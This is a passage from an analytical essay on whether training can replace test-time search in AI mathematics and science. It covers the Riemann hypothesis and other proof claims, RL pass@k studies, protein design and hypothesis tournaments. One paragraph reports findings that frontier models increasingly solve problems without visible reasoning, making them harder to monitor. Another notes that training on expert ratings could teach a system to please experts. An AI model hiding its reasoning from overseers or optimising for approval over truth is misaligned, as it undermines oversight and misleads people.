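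The rumour can't have reduced the search much, since OpenAI still tried all four versions of the problem. Even being told the right version would have provided at most two bits of information. A method narrows the search far more, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had developed one over several years. The 130 billion tokens are therefore better evidence of what it took to complete an existing line of research than of what it would take to solve the problem from its statement alone.

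### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 175,187 Lean files containing about 17 million lines of code, with no accompanying paper. Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) puts the written versions at more than 250,000 pages. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The number theorist Michael Rubinstein also ran his own checks, described in his *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). These included a second, independently written proof checker, which accepted all 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on.

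A version with 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the first, followed on 25 November and also passed. The length of the first version is therefore a poor measure of how much searching the proof required.

In a statement quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge credits himself with the direction and Claude with much of the rest. He writes that he set them on the path of combining two ideas from a simplified setting and guided them to the right analogous situation, but that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

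He gives one example. The proof derives from Sergei Stepanov's argument for a related problem, which relies on multiplicity, roughly the number of times something vanishes at the same point. Multiplicity is hard to find among the whole numbers, so Alpöge and Claude imitated it by applying theta lifts, an operation from the theory of automorphic forms, one after another. For a sum over prime powers up to $X$, Claude suggested a chain of $\sqrt{X}$ lifts, or 1,000 for $X$ = 1,000,000. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

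Claude may have thought of $\sqrt X$ immediately or after rejecting hundreds of alternatives. The public accounts do not report the cost or the number of agents, tokens or failed attempts. Lean cannot supply this information, because it checks only the finished proof.

The psychologist Gary Marcus (2026) doubts that AI could have done this alone. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, he argues that the proof depended on months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. Two earlier attempts with much less mathematical guidance, Claude's in August and OpenAI's in September, both failed, which gives his argument some support. But those attempts used earlier models, and OpenAI cut its own short, so they don't show what the November version of Claude could have done without Alpöge.

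Alpöge's timeline, as Mowshowitz summarises it, is also shorter than "months". It starts on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result related to Stepanov's method, and ends on 16 November with the generalized Riemann hypothesis. If the work started from OpenAI's result, part of the search took place at OpenAI, and Anthropic's figures would not include that part even if Anthropic published them.

### The missing denominator

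Reports of successes usually leave out the failures. Over the summer, OpenAI solved ten open problems with an internal version of its Astra model. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that finding the solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens. That is about $200 per problem, but it excludes the problems that Astra failed to solve. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that there were some, but the company did not disclose how many.

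OpenAI disclosed more about its next release. On 6 October, it published 722 papers on 372 problems and said that it had given the model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) analysed the results. OpenAI listed 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Of all the problems attempted, about 9% had some result, 6% had a full solution and 4% had a complete Lean proof. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

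The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. If the failed attempts took just as long, all 4,000 attempts took about 12,000 hours, or 51 hours for each full solution. That is still far less than Navier–Stokes required. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate 1 to 20 million tokens per result, so the 4,000 attempts might have used 4 to 80 billion.

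*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of these results came from a single prompt to a single agent. That rules out a large team of agents, but one agent can still try and drop many ideas in three hours of thinking. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so outsiders can't check how much searching the others involved. Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples, or 21% of the results, so most were not lucky counterexamples of the kind Gowers thought a computer might find by trying many things.

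One of the most impressive results was OpenAI's proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. (Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2.) OpenAI said this result didn't come from its usual procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it needed far more than three hours. An average over hundreds of results can therefore be quite misleading about the most important ones.

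Success rates also depend on who chooses the problems. Leech and colleagues contrast the October rate with 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. Using a set of problems that someone else fixed in advance avoids part of this difficulty. In February, OpenAI (2026) submitted attempts at all ten problems in a challenge called First Proof, and later judged that at least five had a high chance of being correct. Without a strict evaluator, even the number of successes can be wrong. OpenAI initially thought its answer to another problem was probably correct too, but changed its mind after experts commented.

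### Would a stronger model have needed less?

Full figures for all three proofs would show only how much search was enough for a particular model with particular hints. A better model would need fewer tries, so the figures would set an upper limit on the search each problem requires, but not a lower one.

The number of agents is especially easy to mistake for the number of different ideas they pursued. If 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, they did about 100 years of work in total, so OpenAI needed many agents to get an answer within a week. But many of them may have worked on parts of the same argument, checked one another's work or repeated the same mistakes.

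The best test of how much search a proof needed would be to repeat the search with fewer agents or a stronger model. Tsoukalas and colleagues reran their nine Erdős problems and found that a simpler search with the same language model solved all nine, while smaller models solved none. No comparable rerun seems to exist for Navier–Stokes or the Riemann hypothesis. For the unit distance problem, MindStudio's *Did an Unreleased OpenAI Model Solve 10 Open Math Problems?* repeats a report that Astra succeeded in about 48% of single attempts. This is close to the earlier model's rate at its largest budget, but without knowing Astra's token budget, we can't tell whether the stronger model needed less search.

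The October release is indirect evidence that large teams of agents are often unnecessary. Single agents solved hundreds of open problems, apparently using the Navier–Stokes model or a close successor. But these were different problems from those the large team worked on, and OpenAI chose which ones to give that team.

The zeta-zero records allow a more detailed test because they show which pieces of work the proof used. Half of the subagents contributed nothing to it, and a model with better judgment might have skipped most of them. But one of the failures, the space full of negative squares, gave Claude the idea for E2's brief. E2 then found its theorem only after ruling out the approach in that brief. A stronger model might have started with the positive squares, but Claude reached them by learning from two failures.

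## Can training replace search at the moment of answering?

Search can produce training data that makes later searches shorter, as it did in AlphaProof's training. Suppose a model finds the right idea for one kind of problem once in 1,000 tries. With a reliable evaluator, a search then takes about 1,000 tries per problem. If the model trains on the answers it finds and its success rate rises to one in ten, the next problem of that kind takes about ten tries. A harder problem that used to need a million tries may now need only 10,000, and its solution becomes training data for the next round.

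The training loop needs successes to learn from. A system that makes eight attempts at a problem, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of success, has only a 0.8% chance of succeeding at least once. Training can therefore replace search only after the search has begun to succeed.

### What ten times the training is worth

The best-known measurement of how training compute can substitute for test-time compute comes from Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 small networks with the AlphaZero method. Saved versions of these networks played on a 9 × 9 board, using tree searches of between 1 and 512 positions. Each tenfold increase in training compute allowed a network to play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much search, down to a search of a single position.

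Jones had expected search during play to be much cheaper than training. His explanation for the difference in cost is that a search has to improve only one decision, while training has to improve decisions across the whole game. So the value of extra training depends on how many questions will share it. If the original training costs $T$ and one answer with search costs $S$, ten times the training adds $9T$ and saves $\tfrac{14}{15}S$ per answer. It pays for itself after

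$$N \approx 9.6\,\frac{T}{S}$$

answers. If training costs a million times as much as one answer, that is 9.6 million answers. A game-playing program can reach that number, but a conjecture needs only one proof. For a single open question, the extra training pays only if the search would otherwise cost about ten times as much as the original training run, or if other questions share the bill.

Language models have no equally simple rate. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) fits a single scaling law to pretraining and repeated sampling. Under this law, the best model for repeated sampling is consistently smaller and trained on more text than the best model for a single answer, because each sample from a small model takes less compute. How much smaller it should be depends on the sampling budget.

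### Does reinforcement learning teach anything new?

Developers usually follow pretraining with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether this gives a model new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. They drew up to 1,024 samples per problem from base models, the versions before reinforcement learning, and from their trained versions. They then compared pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k samples. If training adds new abilities, the trained model should solve problems that its base model fails to solve even with many samples.

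The trained models did better on the first try, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them within tens or hundreds of samples. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 samples. On the 30 problems of a 2024 American competition, AIME, a smaller base model solved 23 and its trained version 19, all of them among the 23. Longer training widened the gap on a held-out set of 821 competition problems:

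| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Even in these experiments, trained models sometimes did better than the base model. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms on the same 821 problems, and three produced models that scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 samples. On an easier benchmark, all six did.

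Lucky guesses are another concern. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues removed the problems that were easiest to guess and checked solutions to the hardest ones by hand. They judged that the base model had at least one valid solution to five of six. Their checking may have been lenient, because one of the two base-model solutions they print as correct contains two arithmetic mistakes, each of 100, that cancel out. The results on programming problems follow the same pattern and are more convincing, because a guess almost never passes a full set of tests.

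### About two tries

Pass@k also gives a rough estimate of how many samples the base model needs to match the first try of a model trained with reinforcement learning. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for a 7-billion-parameter mathematical model trained with GRPO, a standard algorithm.

| Benchmark | Trained, 1 sample | Base, 1 sample | Base, 2 samples | Base, 4 samples |
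|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77.5% | 64.5% | 76.2% | 83.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 39.6% | 28.5% | 38.5% | 47.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 10.8% | 7.4% | 11.4% | 16.0% |

The training helped about as much as allowing two tries, or one bit in the simple model of search. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, it helped as much as allowing at least three, because the base model would need 2.7 samples to rise from 10.2% to 25.1% even if every problem were equally hard. Both gains are far smaller than that from searching a million programs, as FunSearch did, which is about 20 bits.

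A user who cannot check answers gets the full benefit of training but none from extra samples. When Lean can check a proof, a higher pass@256 may be more valuable than a higher pass@1.

Extra computation can sometimes replace this training even without an evaluator. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes a method that raises the probability of each answer to a power, which favours answers that were already likely under the base model. At the fourth power, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Sampling from this distribution exactly is impractical, so the method approximates it by repeatedly proposing changes to a draft. Judged on one answer per question, it did about as well as a model trained with reinforcement learning, and sometimes better. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports a compatible finding, that training changes which answers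 a model gives without reshaping how it represents arithmetic errors internally.

### When training reaches further

These results don't rule out that reinforcement learning can teach a new method. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility on puzzles in a programming language they had invented, so no model could have seen the solutions. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 samples per puzzle. Training that rewarded only complete solutions failed because the model never produced one.

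The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed. On its own, this stopped helping after about 100 steps. But when they switched to the strict reward, the model succeeded less than 1% of the time for about 450 steps, then suddenly improved until it solved the whole family. At 768 attempts per step, those 450 steps alone took about 350,000 attempts. The trained model could then solve new puzzles from the family at once, so this is a clear case of a large search during training removing the need for search when answering. In related experiments, the new skills transferred well to harder versions and to combinations of familiar tasks, but poorly to tasks that needed a different idea.

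Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a teacher's solutions to overcome the same obstacle. GRPO trains a model on the difference between each attempt's reward and the average for its group. If every attempt fails, all the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. The researchers therefore added worked solutions to 20 problems near or beyond the model's limit in each of three rounds, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points across five base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Yue and colleagues had also found that imitating a stronger model's solutions raised success at every number of samples. In both cases the new information came from a teacher, so some of the search had already happened elsewhere.

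Chen and colleagues argue that ordinary training teaches a model new things but also makes it lose others. Once a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, 256 attempts would almost certainly include a success, so further training on that problem cannot raise its pass@256 but can still make the model's answers less varied. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves, where training can commit the model to a wrong approach before the right one appears in a sample.

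Chen and colleagues tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but more problems went from solvable to unsolved. Some of these changes are due to chance, since a problem with a one-in-256 chance of being solved on each attempt goes unsolved in 256 attempts 37% of the time. Their method, which concentrates training on problems with few or no successes, matched the base model's pass@256 almost exactly on three benchmarks and beat it by 10 points, or three problems, on AIME 2025.

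In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on human chess games, then on written lines of play, and finally on puzzles with reinforcement learning. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also strengthened wrong moves, so the larger models' pass@16 (the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts) hardly changed. Reinforcement learning was still a good use of computing power once pretraining had gone far enough. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of the total computing budget to spend on it rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew.

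The broadest recent comparison supports those who doubt that training can replace search. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published models with the reasoning models they started from, on physics and mathematics. When the token budget was tight, 82% of the change in first-try scores came from whether the model finished within the budget. With enough tokens, the trained models mainly made fewer mistakes on problems that their base models could also solve. Problems that the base model got wrong in all eight tries added at most 2.1 points, after subtracting the reverse cases. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and 3.5% of these apparent discoveries held up.

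One of the 20 models came from ProRL, a project with unusually long training whose developers had reported new abilities on puzzles. Yang found that the model's whole gain on physics came from finishing in time. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because Yang tested the model on physics and mathematics, not those puzzles. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) defends reinforcement learning on different grounds, attributing its contribution to a few decisions that the base model would not make. A few decisions can matter a great deal in a long proof, where an early mistake may waste all the work after it.

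In 2026 the dispute is mostly about how often training takes a model beyond its base model's reach. Training with ordinary pass-or-fail rewards rarely does, while training with partial credit or teachers can do more. None of these comparisons covers a frontier model. The largest model tested has 32 billion parameters, and the companies behind the 2026 proofs may train for much longer and with better rewards.

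### Writing a program or predicting the answer

A more direct way to compare search with prediction is to train the same network to do each. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, did this with ARC, a collection of puzzles about coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must apply the same transformation to a new grid.

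One version of the network wrote many Python programs for the transformation, and the system kept those that reproduced every example and ran one on the new grid. The other version predicted the answer grid directly. Both started from the same 8-billion-parameter language model and trained on the same artificial puzzles, which another language model had produced by varying 100 hand-written programs.

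The version that wrote programs and the version that predicted grids directly had similar scores, but each failed on most of the puzzles the other solved. To rule out chance, the researchers trained many copies of each from different random starting points. Copies of the same version tended to solve the same puzzles. Writing programs worked better for counting and combining several rules, while direct prediction worked better for perceptual judgments, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or vertical.

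The success of program writing depended heavily on the amount of search. A version that sampled only a few hundred programs solved 14% of the validation puzzles, compared with 32% for direct prediction. With 20,000 samples, program writing solved 38%. Testing programs against the examples was an imperfect check, since about 9% of the programs that fitted all the examples gave a wrong answer on the new grid.

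At its best, direct prediction solved 43% of the puzzles, with some extra training on each puzzle before answering it. A combined system, which used a program if one fitted the examples and a prediction otherwise, solved 56.75%, close to the average person's 60.2%. These figures imply that at most about 24% of the puzzles were solved by both methods. That could still be more than half of what each method solved, so the methods may have overlapped more in the larger systems than in the first experiment.

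Other teams soon confirmed that combining the methods helped. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the report on a public competition, the best entries using only one method scored around 40%, and all the top entries used both. Researchers have since moved on to a harder collection, ARC-AGI-2. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) applies search to this collection and still cites the finding that the two methods succeed on different families of problems. Reasoning models have also made the two methods harder to tell apart, because a single chain of thought can propose a rule, test it on the examples and then predict the grid directly.

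### Hard questions that became routine

Questions near the limit of what models can do may not stay there for long. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult mathematics problems with known answers. When it appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

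In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), the same model got 49 of 50 unpublished physics research calculations right, at an average cost of under $3 each. A typical one would take a world expert up to a day. The researchers had first marked several correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained errors.

Models used written reasoning on both benchmarks, so neither result shows that training has removed search. The FrontierMath result also does not separate the effect of better training from that of more test-time compute. But $3 pays for only a modest search, far less than the millions of dollars that OpenAI spent on Navier–Stokes. The physics questions were also well defined, so nobody had to decide what to calculate, which reduced the search further.

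Open-ended work still takes many steps. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) tests models on complete physics research projects. GPT-6 Astra, at its highest setting, averaged 108 steps and 194 tool calls, such as running code, in runs that took about 1.7 hours and cost about $27 each. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model also at its highest setting, averaged 154 steps and 117 tool calls, in runs that took about one hour and cost about $10. The newer model took fewer steps, but it made more tool calls in each step, and its runs took longer and cost more.

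### Search inside the network

The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning. An OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

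An answer without written steps can still come from a search. For the earlier puzzle of choosing numbers from 3, 9, 14, 20 and 27 that add up to 43, a small network could do an exhaustive search in a single forward pass. It would calculate all 32 possible sums at once in one layer, compare each with 43 in the next, and output the subset that matches. With fifty numbers, the first layer would need about $10^{15}$ units, so the method works only when there are few candidates or when the network has learned in training which ones to leave out.

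A forward pass can compare many candidates at once, but it has little capacity to use failed attempts to guide later ones. Each result can influence only the layers after it, so a search in which every attempt depends on the last soon runs out of layers. This is consistent with the theoretical limits on fixed-depth networks.

Chess networks gave some evidence of looking ahead in this way, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, provides stronger evidence. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned Sokoban by trial and error, with no search program attached. Simple probes could read from its activations which way it planned to push each box. When the researchers changed these plans, the network's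 moves changed to match, so the plans were helping to choose the moves. The plans seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, much like a standard search algorithm.

The Sokoban network runs its layers several times per move and carries its internal state forward, so its planning can extend over many passes. It also played better when it had extra computing time before moving. Some language models now use loops too. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that matched written reasoning on mathematics problems while reasoning 2.5 to 6.9 times faster. This doesn't establish that the model was searching, because the loops might simply carry out a calculation in order.

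Looping doesn't yet let a network search for as long as a question requires. *Parcae* (2026) finds that in looped language models, the benefit of running extra loops levels off near the number used in training. A model trained with eight loops would gain little from running 800. If a question needs a much longer search than the model ran in training, the rest has to happen outside the model.

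## Can an empirical question be answered without new experiments?

If a theorem has a proof, the axioms already determine the answer and finding it takes only computation, so more training and more search can both help. A question about the natural world may also depend on facts that nobody has collected yet, and computation cannot supply those.

Suppose every patient who took a new drug also changed their diet, and all of them recovered. Perhaps the drug cured them, or perhaps the diet did. The recoveries are equally likely under both explanations. By Bayes' rule,

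$$\frac{P(\text{drug}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{diet}\mid\text{data})}=\frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{drug})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{diet})}\times\frac{P(\text{drug})}{P(\text{diet})}.$$

The middle fraction is 1, so the data leave the odds unchanged. If the odds started even, no reasoner can do better than a coin toss. Giving the drug to patients who keep their old diet would distinguish the two explanations.

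Background knowledge can help decide between explanations that fit the data equally well. If similar drugs have cured similar illnesses, the drug is the more likely explanation from the start, and an AI system trained on a wide range of literature may be able to draw on such cases when the doctors don't know of them. It would then be relying on experiments that other people had already done.

### How much can the data leave open?

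Let $Y$ be the answer and $D$ everything a system knows, including the accepted laws of nature. The conditional entropy

$$H(Y\mid D)=-\sum_d P(d)\sum_y P(y\mid d)\log_2 P(y\mid d)$$

is the average number of bits still missing after an ideal reasoner has drawn every possible conclusion from $D$. It is one bit for the drug and the diet. For a provable theorem it is zero as soon as $D$ contains the axioms, even if nobody has found the proof, because entropy takes no account of how long the reasoning takes. In the $1/p$ model, a system could make up for missing bits by testing candidates on a computer. It can't do that for bits that are missing from $D$ itself.

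Fano's inequality turns the missing bits into a minimum error rate. If there are $M$ possible answers and a system's guess is wrong with probability $P_e$, then

$$h(P_e)+P_e\log_2(M-1)\ \ge\ H(Y\mid D),$$

where $h(P_e)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $P_e$ and is never more than one bit. With two possible answers the second term is zero, so one missing bit forces an error rate of 50%. With 1,024 possible answers and six missing bits, the error rate is again at least about 50%. This holds for every network and every search, because calculations on $D$ cannot add information about $Y$.

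A yes-or-no experiment supplies at most one bit of information on average. Suppose 64 explanations are equally likely. Testing them one at a time takes about 32 tests on average, while tests that each rule out half of the remaining explanations need only six. Good reasoning about which tests to run can therefore avoid most of the experiments, but at least six are still needed on average.

A real test usually supplies less than one bit of information. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate requires almost no resources, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. If a yes-or-no test gives the wrong result 20% of the time, it supplies at most 0.28 bits, so obtaining six missing bits takes at least 22 such tests on average.

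Nobody can calculate $H(Y\mid D)$ for a serious scientific question, since $D$ would include millions of papers. So when an AI system fails to answer one, we often can't tell whether the data lacked the answer or the system missed it. Some empirical questions could also, in principle, be answered by calculation alone, as in mathematics. For example, whether two given proteins bind follows in principle from known physics, but the exact calculation is far too large for any computer, so biologists make the proteins and test them.

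### Designing proteins with GPT-6

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose language models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. One task was to design small proteins that attach to a chosen target. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, the model started on one target, the immune receptor IL-7Rα, by proposing how a designed protein might interact with it. The model then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that interaction.

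For the laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, and specialized models supplied amino-acid sequences for them and chose which candidates to make. OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 designs against five targets and detected binding for 35 of them, or 10.9%. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent tests reaches 95% when

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.109)}\approx 26.$$

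This figure averages five targets that differ greatly in difficulty. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese news page, lists 18 hits for IL-17A, eight for VEGF-A, five for PD-L1, three for IL-7Rα and one for TrkA. If Onava tested about 64 designs per target, a 95% chance of at least one hit would take about nine tests for IL-17A and about 190 for TrkA, although the TrkA figure is very uncertain because it is based on one hit. Designs from the same model may also share a mistake, in which case testing more of them helps less than the formula implies.

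The 10.9% measures the whole process, not GPT-6.2 alone. The specialized models had already filtered the candidates, and a stricter filter could raise the rate without any improvement in the designs. Even with this help, the rate was below the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design model. At 19%, about 14 tests would be enough. But that paper used a partly different set of targets, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

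GPT-6 did much better when it started from antibodies that already worked. It wrote 182 new sequences for the binding loops of six nanobodies, and 128 (70%) bound their targets. In a similar test with fragments of five therapeutic antibodies, 179 of 272 redesigned versions still bound. At a 70% success rate, three tests give a 97% chance of at least one success. Earlier experiments had found a shape that fits the target, so the model had to supply far fewer bits of information.

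On a computer benchmark for designing proteins around a given structural feature, OpenAI's best internal model succeeded on 43.7% of designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. Nobody has yet tested those designs in a laboratory. The GPT-6 models are also weak at predicting a protein's complete structure from its sequence, as oaoage notes, which is one reason the process still needs specialized predictors.

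Without the laboratory, OpenAI could not have told which 287 of its 322 plausible designs would fail. Binding is also only the first requirement for a drug. Onava's result does not show whether the proteins attach to anything else, survive in the body or help patients.

### GNoME's crystals

Materials scientists can do more of their testing by simulation. A crystal is stable if no combination of other materials made from the same atoms has lower energy. Computers can estimate these energies with density functional theory, an approximate form of quantum mechanics. GNoME, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, uses a neural network to select which crystals to simulate.

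The system generates candidates, for example by swapping elements in known crystals, and the network predicts the energy of each one. The simulator then checks the most promising ones, and the results become training data for the next round. In early rounds, the simulator confirmed fewer than 6% of the crystals that the network selected as stable. By the end, it confirmed more than 80%. In the $1/p$ model, that reduces the number of simulations needed to find a stable crystal from at least 16 to between one and two.

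Google DeepMind's GNoME found 2.2 million crystals that looked stable compared with those already known. About 380,000 remained when its developers also compared the new crystals with one another. Pushmeet Kohli, in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, describes this work as charting "new universes of stable materials". Experimenters had independently made 736 of the structures, which is good evidence that many of the predictions are sound. This number doesn't give a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the others.

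But the simulator treats crystals as perfectly ordered and at absolute zero, and low energy does not guarantee that anyone can make a material or would have a use for it. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many of the listed compounds contain radioactive elements too scarce for practical use.

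In 2023, the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Its team had chosen the targets using stability calculations from a public database and from Google DeepMind. A group that included the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the A-Lab's X-ray measurements and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They judged that about two-thirds of the reported successes were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same positions in the crystal. The simulations had assumed that each element keeps to its own positions, and the automated analysis had not properly accounted for sharing, so the A-Lab had run the experiments without distinguishing new ordered compounds from known disordered ones.

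### Tournaments of hypotheses

In biology, hypotheses are often sentences rather than structures, and no simulator can score them. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that uses language models to evaluate them. Given a research goal, some agents propose hypotheses from the literature and others criticise them. A ranking agent runs a tournament in which it compares hypotheses through debate and uses the results to give them Elo ratings. Other agents combine and improve the best hypotheses, and the new versions enter the tournament.

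Across 203 research goals, the best ratings kept rising as Co-Scientist used more computing time. These ratings came from the system's own tournaments, so they may reflect persuasiveness as much as truth. When experts compared the outputs of four AI systems on 11 goals, they preferred Co-Scientist's, but only slightly. Its average rank was 2.36, compared with the 2.5 expected from random ranking.

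A much larger study also suggests caution about automated judges. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists provided 25,139 sets of ratings of AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. Automated evaluators' ratings agreed only weakly with theirs. A model trained on the scientists' ratings did better, but the scientists tended to favour ideas that resembled their own. Training on their ratings could therefore make a system better at pleasing experts without making its ideas true more often.

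Laboratory tests are better evidence, and Co-Scientist has had a few. For one, the team asked it to find new uses for 2,300 approved drugs across 34 cancers, or 78,200 possible pairs. Oncologists reviewed its 30 best suggestions for acute myeloid leukaemia and chose five drugs to test on cancer cells. Three inhibited the cells.

In a harder test, the team asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts selected the top three, and one, KIRA6, had a clear effect. It halved the growth of one type of leukaemia cell at an eighteenth of the concentration needed to do the same to non-cancerous control cells. But two of the other three leukaemia types were less sensitive to KIRA6 than the control cells, so in patients with those types, the drug might harm healthy cells at doses too low to slow the cancer.

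Co-Scientist also proposed three kinds of drug for liver fibrosis, a scarring disease, and two of them reduced scarring in small lab-grown pieces of human liver tissue. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Gary Peltz, the Stanford geneticist who ran the study, had chosen two drugs himself, and neither helped. The comparison is too small to show that Co-Scientist chooses better than an expert. If two of five drugs work, a random choice of three would include both 30% of the time.

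### How new were the answers?

The best-known result concerns stretches of DNA that help spread antibiotic resistance between species of bacteria. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team had spent most of a decade finding out how this DNA gets into different species. It makes its own shells but takes tails from various viruses, and the different tails let it enter different bacteria. The team had not yet published this finding when Penadés gave Co-Scientist the problem. Two days later, Co-Scientist produced a list of five explanations with the team's at the top.

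Penadés at first suspected that Google had access to his computer, which the company denied. But Co-Scientist's explanation was closer to published work than it seemed. New Scientist reported in 2025 that his team had published a paper two years earlier showing that the DNA takes tails from viruses, and that Co-Scientist had received this paper. Penadés said that everything had already been published in separate pieces, which the system put together.

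Critics made a similar objection to the liver results, because researchers had already studied the proposed types of drug as treatments for scarring. In the leukaemia work, binimetinib, one of the three drugs that succeeded in the first test, had already shown limited success in a clinical trial with patients whose cancer had returned. Gottweis and colleagues present their suggestion as new because it is for untreated patients. Even KIRA6 acts on a protein that others had explored as a target in leukaemia, as stated in Co-Scientist's own report.

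Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse that appeared in *Nature* on the same day in May 2026, automates more of the steps after the first hypothesis. One of its agents analyses laboratory results, which the system uses to propose the next experiments. It identified possible new drug targets this way. People still carry out the experiments, and any treatment would need further laboratory tests and clinical trials, as Nature Asia reports. Google is opening Co-Scientist to other researchers through a tool called Hypothesis Generation, according to Google's *4 ways researchers are collaborating with Co-Scientist to solve big problems*.

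### Answers already in the library

The dispute over novelty supports the view that many empirical questions need no new experiment. If the evidence about viral tails was already in print, then $H(Y\mid D)$ was small, but no one had connected the findings. Penadés's team spent years on experiments, and with an earlier suggestion from Co-Scientist they could have known which ones to do first.

In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson formed a medical hypothesis without AI by combining published findings. One set of papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and another that people with Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts blood flow to the fingers, tend to have unusually viscous blood. Hardly any researchers cited both. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, but finding out whether it worked required a clinical trial. A small one later found that fish oil helped some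 patients.

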